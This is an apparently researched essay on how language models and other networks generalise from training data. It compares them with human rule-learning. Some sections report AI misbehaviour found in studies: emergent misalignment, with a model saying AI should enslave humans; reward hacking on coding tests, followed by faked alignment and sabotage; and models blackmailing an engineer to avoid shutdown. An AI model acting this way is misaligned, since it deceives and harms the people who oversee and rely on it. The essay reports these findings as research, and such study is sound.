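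The order of training can matter even when tests show little difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained language model with about a billion weights. They finished pretraining each copy on a different 500 million tokens, then fine-tuned all six identically. One copy had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and another on text about safety, which included harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. After fine-tuning, these two scored within about one percentage point of each other on tests of ability, instruction-following and refusal of harmful requests.

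The researchers then trained both copies on the same set of preferred and rejected answers. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points, and the safety-text copy's fell by 24. The protection depended on the safety text coming last, and it almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens made up a very small fraction of the earlier training. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in later stages, where models with equal accuracy responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

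Before that last stage, a developer who knew only the shared training task and the test scores would have had no reason to expect the two copies to diverge. But a developer who also knew which text came last would have had some basis for predicting which copy would keep more of its refusals, because Lu and colleagues found the same effect in a second family of models.

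## How language models extend what they are fine-tuned on

A language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning, whereas a maze agent starts with random weights and learns about mazes only from its own runs. The language model's training text includes patient teachers, fraudsters and villains in novels, and the model can imitate each of them to some extent. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples usually fits several of these existing patterns, so training on it may strengthen a broad pattern across contexts instead of adding a narrow new one.

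### Patterns left by pretraining

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) used invented facts to study how language models extend what they are fine-tuned on. For example, they fine-tuned a model on sentences saying that in a certain novel the emblem of Paris shows a crab, the emblem of Tokyo a zebra, and so on. Every European place had the crab and every Asian place the zebra, but the sentences never mentioned continents. The researchers then asked the model for the emblem of Munich, a city that was not in the fine-tuning data. The list of emblems implies nothing about Munich, so a model that reliably answers "crab" for such cities is using something it learned in pretraining.

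They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Every model learned its training cases perfectly, but its success on new cases depended on the relation. The best predictor of that success was how accurately a *linear probe*, a simple formula, could recover the original fact, such as the continent, from the model's activations (the numbers its layers pass on) before fine-tuning. The researchers reduced the activations for each place to 16 numbers. The probe scored each continent by a weighted sum of those numbers and picked the highest. They measured its accuracy on places they had not used to fit it.

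Within each model, this accuracy correlated with the model's later success on new cases at between 0.87 and 0.92 across the relations, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers allowed for how well the model knew the original facts, how many answers and training cases there were, and how often the places appeared in pretraining text. So a model may state correctly that Munich is in Europe and still not use that fact when it learns about emblems. The models' mistakes are also consistent with this. When a model gave a European city the zebra, "Asia" was more likely to be among the probe's top answers for that city than among the pretrained model's own.

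This probably happens because training on one input also changes the output for other inputs that use the same weights in the same way, as in the game with the exit and the coin. If the activations for Paris and Munich are alike in the relevant respect, an update that makes "crab" more probable for Paris also makes it more probable for Munich. Mehri and Schütze knew the relation behind each list because they had put it there, but a developer with an ordinary fine-tuning set would first have to guess which of the model's many patterns the examples fit.

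### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a harmful case of broad generalisation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The data contained no opinions or life advice. But when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model open questions on other subjects, it sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

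In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version gave almost no misaligned answers. Both versions train the model to write the same code, but in the original the code harms a user who trusted the assistant, while in the control it is what the user requested.

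The description-length prior offers one way to understand this if, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose, we measure a rule's length by what must be added to what the model already has. Suppose pretraining has left the model with a pattern for "an assistant that harms its users", and selecting that pattern as the broad rule to follow takes 10 bits. The narrow rule, "harm users when writing code and help them otherwise", needs those 10 bits plus, say, 5 more for the condition. Both rules fit the 6,000 examples, but the prior favours the broad one by 32 to 1. In the control data, "do what the user asks" also fits every example. The model already follows that rule, so only how readily it writes such code has to change.

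These bit counts are made up, and the account predicts a more consistent change than Betley and colleagues found, since their model still answered normally about 80 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted such models' activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The activations a test question produced before the fine-tuning also helped predict how misaligned the answer would be afterwards. Both findings suggest that the fine-tuning strengthens something the original model already had.

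They do not explain why training fails to find the narrow rule. None of the learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried helped. We would expect this if narrow solutions are hard to reach, but another schedule might still work.

A developer who inspects the fine-tuning data sees only faulty code or bad financial tips and can easily miss the broad misalignment it causes. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, therefore train a small add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to describe its own behaviour. The add-on detected all seven hidden behaviours they tested, including broad misalignment that was not obvious from the data. It also produced some false reports, but about half as many as an earlier method.

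### What models learn from rewarded cheating

Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves, but reinforcement learning can produce them by accident, when a model finds a way to pass the tests for a coding task without solving the problem. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. The reward is incorrect on these tasks, so the cheating isn't goal misgeneralisation. But the model's behaviour on other kinds of task, that were never rewarded, still extends its training record.

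*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents that described ways to cheat, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also became misaligned on every test the researchers ran. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work.

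In 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported a very different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. But scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of misalignment stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions stayed at around 1 per cent.

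The cheating itself generalised only partly. Yudelson and Ivanov found that the models cheated much more in situations that resembled their training, and elsewhere often tried one trick and stopped. In one test, a model could have found and read the file that calculated its reward. It usually didn't look, but on the few occasions when it did, it took advantage of what it found. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected a model with a general drive for reward to improve about evenly on every test where cheating could increase its reward. They concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks with a slight inclination to use them, although longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general.

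A team at the UK's AI Security Institute had also tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models, and got something in between.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | AI Security Institute | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own | Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b |
| Documents about cheating before reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No |
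| Tasks | Anthropic's real coding tasks | Programming contest problems with three ways to cheat | Varied coding tasks with many ways to cheat |
| Misalignment beyond cheating | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent, with scores of about 4 to 12 per cent in the best cases | Essentially none |

When Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned Kimi and GPT-OSS on examples of bad behaviour, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, both models became broadly misaligned, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation. The choice may still matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. A commenter on their post suggested that Claude models behave more like one character across contexts, so a change in one context spreads more easily to others.

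The documents are a more promising explanation. They may have taught Anthropic's model to treat cheating as one trait of a malicious character, so that rewarding the cheating strengthened the character's other traits too. A model that discovers cheats by trial and error might learn them only as useful techniques. But MacDiarmid and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they described the cheats in the prompt and used no documents, so the documents aren't necessary. The prompt could have had a similar effect on how the model classified its behavior.

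The variety of cheats may affect how broadly a model generalises. A model that can rely on two or three tricks that always work might learn something like "I am a cheat", while one that needs a different trick for each task might learn the tricks separately. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected the opposite, that cheats a model can't memorise would lead to broader generalisation. They also doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's, which counts against this explanation. The learning algorithms also differed. The AI Security Institute found that its results depended on a penalty for moving far from the original model's outputs, and Yudelson and Ivanov used no such penalty.

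In some of these experiments, the model's interpretation of the cheating does seem to matter. One of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. As with the security class, the same behaviour then no longer implies bad intentions. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by adding a prompt partway through training that called cheating a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model". The models briefly cheated less, then resumed cheating without becoming misaligned in other ways. This counts against a simple version of the idea that interpretation matters, but the test was weak because the models never mentioned the warning in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

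Pretraining could also have changed how models generalise from learning to cheat. Another commenter pointed out that recent training text describes many coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise ordinary. A newer model that learns to cheat could therefore come to act like one of these assistants instead of a villain. The commenter thought this might apply to Kimi but probably not to GPT-OSS. If it does apply, models rewarded for the same cheating would behave differently in other situations depending on their pretraining text.

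The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference was decisive. Published results may also overstate how common the broad effect is. According to one commenter, several people had tried to cause broad misalignment by rewarding cheating, but they failed and didn't publish their results.

### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a numerical rule. They define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic" (given to excessive flattery and agreement). In one experiment they fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights on unsafe medical advice, with different amounts of data, step sizes and other settings. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice about medicine and about other subjects, such as do-it-yourself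 repairs. The rates approximately followed the formula

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate on the training subject and p_out the rate on the other subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time will then give unsafe repair advice 16 per cent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 98 per cent, the repair rate rises to about 50 per cent.

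The researchers fitted one line to all five models for each pair of subjects. In the 14 pairs they highlight, covering both personas, the line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, accounting for a median of 94 per cent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, for example, OLMo-3 had a slope β of only 0.16 for medical advice, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

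Most training settings changed how much of the trained behaviour a model learned, but hardly changed the line relating that amount to how much the behaviour spread to other subjects. A smaller step size, for example, reduced unsafe repair advice mainly because the model also learned less of the medical behaviour. The choice of layers made more difference in the medical example, where the line's slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. For sycophancy, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the behaviour spread almost completely to the other subjects.

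Mukherjee and colleagues also produced the unsafe persona without changing any weights. They calculated the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations on unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions, then added it to the original model's activations. Doing this in a middle layer made the model give unsafe advice about medicine and other subjects. This is fairly direct evidence that a single internal pattern can cause unsafe behaviour across subjects.

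Like latent policy gradients, the method can predict how a model will behave on a new subject only after other models have been tested on that subject. A developer who has measured the rate of unsafe repair advice in several earlier models can use it to forecast the rate in the next model, but can't use it to discover a kind of bad behaviour that nobody has looked for.

Behaviour trained under one set of instructions can also appear under another. Developers often place a *system prompt*, a standing instruction, before the user's messages. OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures when a system prompt asked for a nerdy character, and its chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they made no sense. To explain this kind of spread, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant it resembles when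 nobody asks for anything else, also influences its behaviour under other instructions. Training that changes the default persona should therefore have widespread effects, while training under a prompt that produces a very different character should have more local ones.

Researchers fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. They trained each behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They defined a behaviour's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default values. The farther a prompt moved the activations, the narrower the behaviour trained under it tended to be. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged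 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They took a prompt that asked for a playful character and trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under that prompt as it would by default. Then they fine-tuned it on each behaviour under the playful prompt. The narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero, and that of sycophancy from 26 to 5.6, but that of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The effects were smaller when they instead trained the model to respond under the playful prompt as it would for various other characters, which brought the prompt only part of the way to the default. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the distance and kept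 the later fine-tuning the same.

Their method has one practical advantage over the lines Mukherjee and colleagues fitted, because a developer can measure a prompt's distance from the default before any fine-tuning. But it predicts only whether a known behaviour will spread to other prompts, so it doesn't predict that training on insecure code will lead to remarks about enslaving humans.

### Training on stated reasons

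Telling the model what the examples are for may help if a developer can't foresee every case. Much fine-tuning uses people's choices between two answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that such a choice doesn't fully determine the principle behind it, since several unrelated or even conflicting reasons could lead to it.

Suppose raters always prefer an assistant that refuses to give callers an employee's home address. They may want to protect the employee, or they may think an assistant should never share personal information. If an ambulance crew calls because the employee has collapsed at home, only the first reason supports giving the address. A thousand more refusals to salespeople would fit both reasons equally well, but one sentence explaining that the rule exists to keep employees safe would favour the first. People often appeal to a written rule's purpose when they face a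 case its authors didn't foresee.

The model still has to interpret that sentence, including whether "safe" covers safety from embarrassment and how sure the assistant must be that the caller is from an ambulance crew. The developer can add further explanations, but the model has to interpret those too, like the pupil who is told that "add 2" means skipping one number each time. A stated reason helps mainly because the model has learned from pretraining how people use words such as "safe", and will probably apply them to new cases much as people do, as long as the cases are ordinary.

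Two leading developers now publish documents that rely heavily on stated reasons. Anthropic released one, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a detailed account of how the company wants its model Claude to behave, with a thorough explanation of why. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules may not cover a situation, or people can apply them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. It also acknowledges that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic therefore keeps some firm rules, and thinks they make most sense when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a fixed commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

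OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec warns against following instructions only literally, which will fail in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgement with the model's. A model is supposed to raise considerations that might change the user's mind, then let the user decide.

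This still leaves a lot to interpretation, since a model has to decide when a consideration is worth raising. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. If honesty, care and the user's wishes all support the same answer, the example doesn't show which should take priority when they conflict, just as a CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place at the end doesn't show whether the goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level.

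The most detailed experiments on whether reasons help come from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in fictional situations where an AI system could achieve its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, an assistant with access to a company's emails learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and averaged the results of three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

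| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the kinds below | | 22% |
| An assistant behaves well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

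Every example in the first training set showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell by only a third. The advice data worked far better with a tenth as much text, even though the assistant in it only talked with users and had no chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues infer that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour matters more than showing it the right actions.

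That conclusion is plausible, but the data sets also differed in other ways. The researchers got the better examples by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about ethics and honesty, and those instructions may have improved more than the explanations. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The comparison shows that the quality of the responses is very important, but it does not separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of good advice.

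The researchers also found that a model can do well on a test because it was trained on similar situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The experimental model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on test-like situations.

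Kutasov and colleagues next tried training models, before the chat training, on artificial documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The best version reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Models that could recall the constitution better also tended to behave better. But a model still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so it had not fully applied the description to itself.

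OpenAI had less success with a related method in March 2026. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. Before teaching the copies to reason, the researchers trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about systems that choose badly, and the third on neither. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The first two did not differ consistently in more realistic conversations, and all three had about the same average scores on tasks where the model acted on its own.

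This does not directly contradict Anthropic's result. OpenAI's documents were scenarios rather than an account of the model's own principles, and OpenAI deliberately left out the usual safety training. Anthropic's models also went through chat training that could build on the documents. But OpenAI's documents did include the reasons for each AI system's choice, so putting reasons in the training text is not enough on its own.

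Models can also learn a principle and apply it too widely. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about good traits and on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations improved behaviour on all the safety tests, which differed from the training data in various ways, and the documents improved it on most. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably act on them. In one case, a model trained to ask for clarification when a request was unclear began to ask even about "What is 1+1?". Each training example was reasonable, but almost all called for a clarifying question, so they also fitted the rule "always ask". The document that worked best also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them, although the researchers did not test whether those explanations were why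 it worked best.

Another approach is to train a model to apply whatever principles it receives. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), each training prompt comes with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool, and the model learns to criticise and revise its own draft using them. Because the principles keep changing, the model can't succeed by memorising the behaviour that one set requires. The researchers test it on principles and subjects that were not in the training data. Another language model, which the researchers checked against human judgements, scores the responses, so the results also depend on how that model interprets the principles.

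## How people and learned systems extend rules differently

People also learn most of their rules from finitely many examples. The few dozen cups a child has seen fit countless rules for the word "cup", yet children mostly agree on which new objects are cups. Researchers can give people and networks the same task and check whether they go beyond their examples in the same way. Any differences are clues to what people rely on.

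### Shape and texture

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found in 1988 that young children who learn a made-up name for a new object mostly extend it to other objects of the same shape, even if those objects differ in size or material. The single example fits "things of this shape" and "things made of this stuff" equally well, so the preference for shape comes from the children.

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave image networks a similar choice, using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People go by the shape about 95 per cent of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), while ResNet-50, a standard network, goes by the texture in 70 to 80 per cent of trials. Children aged four to six choose the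 shape 88 per cent of the time. Cats in ordinary photographs have both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network can learn to label them correctly from either.

Brown and Young, whose maze agents favoured shape on average, cited evidence that such networks classify by shape. Researchers still disagree about what the conflict pictures measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people often disagree about which texture the standard pictures show. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a new set of pictures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that blanking out the texture around the object raises a network's shape score, even though the network and the shape stay the same.

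*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tests networks by suppressing one kind of information at a time. With texture suppressed, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.80 and people scored 0.98. With local shape (the small-scale detail of an object's form) suppressed, the network scored 0.28 and people scored 0.76. The network may therefore differ from people mainly in depending much more on local shape.

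Training can reduce the difference. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training a ResNet-50 on images altered to imitate how human vision develops from infancy. One version then chose by shape 83 per cent of the time, close to the figure for young children, though its ordinary accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that networks also relied more on shape when language guided their training, and in the suppression tests the model closest to people was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The tendency to extend labels by texture or fine detail therefore depends partly on what networks see in training and what they learn alongside it, and isn't built into neural networks in general.

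### Invented languages

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have no built-in guarantee of *systematicity*, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways according to rules. Someone who learns a new adjective, for example, can immediately use it in many different sentences. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the networks of their day for this ability with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must turn into actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK.

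*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set. They did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than any in training, or when they had to use a word such as "jump" in combinations after learning it only on its own. Later methods reached near-perfect scores on SCAN, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that these methods needed extra training data or special architectures.

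Adults already know English, so they can't be tested fairly on "jump twice". Lake and Baroni therefore invented similar languages, and first reported how people learned them in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019). In a later version, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding colour three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Participants saw 14 examples and then had to work out 10 new instructions, some of which used longer combinations of these words than any example.

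Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared how 25 people and a small transformer with 1.4 million weights performed on this task. They had trained the network on 100,000 tasks, each with its own invented language, so that it would learn how to pick up a new language from a few examples. This kind of training is called *meta-learning*.

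| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The people and the network got similar scores after very different training. The people spent about 23 minutes on the experiment, learned one function word at a time, and got corrections while they studied. The network was trained on a huge number of similar languages. Its errors resembled people's partly because the researchers had added human-like mistakes to its training answers at about the rate they saw in people. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the training tasks. A version trained for SCAN failed every test that required longer action sequences.

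Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined how far the network's ability extends. Their copy of it got 95.2 per cent of new instructions right on the original kind of test. They then gave it examples of two function words, one that reversed the order of its neighbours and one that kept it, and tested it on instructions that alternated between the two. In one arrangement, it answered the inner and outer parts of the instruction correctly at least 98.8 per cent of the time each, but never got the whole instruction right. It mostly answered as if the reversing word had appeared every time. All the rules and lengths were of kinds it had practised.

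Another of their tests shows how a regularity in the training data can override the examples a network is given. Every simple word in the network's training languages stood for exactly one colour. Willkomm and colleagues gave it examples that together implied that "dax" meant blue followed by yellow. The network could reproduce all the examples correctly, but given "dax" alone, it produced one colour. A third weakness was in handling instructions longer than the eight-word maximum in training. The network's accuracy fell from 64.5 per cent on eight-word instructions to 16.3 per cent on nine-word ones and below 1 per cent on ten-word ones.

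Nobody knows how people would do on these harder tests. Someone who could work out both parts of an instruction would probably manage the whole, at least usually. But people got a fifth of the easier instructions wrong, and many of their errors also treated every word as a single colour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), an earlier critique of the 2023 network, suggests that people have an advantage because they can go back over the rules they have guessed, notice that something doesn't fit, and revise them.

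### The rules behind correct answers

Recent reasoning models can also revise their guesses, since they write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these models with people on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the puzzles when given the grids as tables of numbers, while people, who saw pictures, solved 73 per cent.

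The researchers also asked for the rule in words. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and a participant wrote almost exactly that. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example in the puzzle but gave the wrong result on the test grid. The code numbers were an arbitrary way to record the colours, and someone looking at the picture would not see them.

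About 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or unintended, compared with about 19 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Part of this difference may come from the input, because people who received tables of numbers might also look for patterns in the numbers. The researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

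Newer models still extend such rules unevenly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested several openly available models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, but no model got all ten grids right in even 24 per cent of puzzles. These two figures would be equal if a model always got either all or none of a puzzle's grids right, and the second would be only about 1 per cent if its mistakes fell at random. The actual result is between these two cases, so these models often have a rule that works for only some of a puzzle's grids, or they apply the right rule unreliably.

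Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' activations across puzzles, which the designers had grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". The activations were more alike for puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, whichever concept the puzzles belonged to. Sorting the puzzles by operation is sensible, but it differs from the designers' grouping.

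### Addition beyond the trained length

Unlike some puzzles, addition leaves no doubt about the intended rule. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six small and mid-sized language models, with about 125 million to 7 billion weights, on sums up to a certain length, then tested them on slightly longer sums. The table shows the results for four of the models, with and without some of the remedies the researchers tried.

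| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Accuracy at trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Separate input and output for numbers | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Numerical information added to the text | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
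| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Numerical information added to the text | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Labels for each digit's column | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Numerical information added to the text | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

A person who adds on paper also makes more mistakes with longer numbers, because each extra column is another chance to slip, but these mistakes increase gradually. The Llama model got 94 per cent of sums with up to 15 digits right, so if its errors were slips of this kind, it would still have got most sums of 16 or 17 digits right. It got only one in a thousand of them right, which shows that what it had learned was tied to the lengths in its training record.

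The column labels helped most at the longest lengths. They mark which digits belong together but include no procedure for carrying. As Barman and colleagues acknowledge, they work by giving the model a better inductive bias. Information about the numbers was not enough by itself. In the ordinary Llama model, a linear probe could recover the last digit of the sum from the activations only 13 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Adding numerical information raised this to 85 per cent, but the model's accuracy on longer sums still collapsed.

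The other three remedies concerned a different rule, deciding whether all the numbers in a list are positive. The researchers put a procedure for this in Llama-3.1-70B's prompt, trained small transformers from scratch to write out each intermediate step, and changed how the network weighs parts of its input. The procedure helped on short and medium-length lists, and training on the steps delayed the collapse until the lists were longer, but none of the remedies prevented it.

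Barman and colleagues tested ten models separately on forming an abstract rule and on applying it. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, solved 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of ordinary school word problems. When they had to write a formula for one problem and then use it on a matching one, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent, a much larger difference. Both scores fell by about half when the quantities had up to 13 digits. Most of that fall probably came from the arithmetic, because Qwen3-32B did about as poorly when it was given the same labelled quantities and didn't have to write a formula first (45.3 per cent correct, compared with 43.5 per cent with a formula).

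The researchers also gave models a rule and checked their working. On yes-or-no geometry questions, where guessing gets half right, OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4 per cent correctly but gave sound working in only 17.6 per cent of cases. They gave Qwen3-32B a complete procedure for adding column by column, and its accuracy fell from 90 per cent on five-digit sums to 39 per cent on 35-digit ones. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, its steps led to 100000, but it then gave the right answer, 96460, which it must have found some other way.

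Step-by-step working didn't reliably help in these tests. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B got 26 per cent right when it answered directly and 14 per cent when prompted to plan and calculate step by step. But the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, which allows long reasoning before an answer, and didn't test tools. A model that can run code can pass a long sum to a program, much as a person uses a calculator, so it only has to choose the right program.

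Beger and colleagues did test both kinds of help. When the puzzles were given as number tables, more reasoning raised o3's score from 68 to 77 per cent, while access to the programming language Python made almost no difference. When they were given as pictures, Python raised its score from 6 to 29 per cent. The addition results are good evidence about small models with special training and larger ones that answer without extended reasoning, but they don't show how well the best current systems add. The addition studies also included no people, so the comparison with human addition rests on everyday experience.

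### How people keep to a shared rule

People with similar bodies and senses tend to notice the same features. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, the philosopher Pettit begins with this sensitivity to features and asks what else creatures would need to follow rules. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors will also peck at new triangular doors of other colours. But the pigeon isn't trying to get triangles right, because it has no idea of triangles, apart from the particular doors, that it could try to apply and get wrong.

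Pettit argues that acting together supplies part of what is missing. People who hunt together have to think about a kind of animal and expect their partners to have the same kind in mind. Suppose they call it a "tigroo". If they disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo, they could still leave the disagreement unresolved, each using the word for whatever strikes them as a tigroo.

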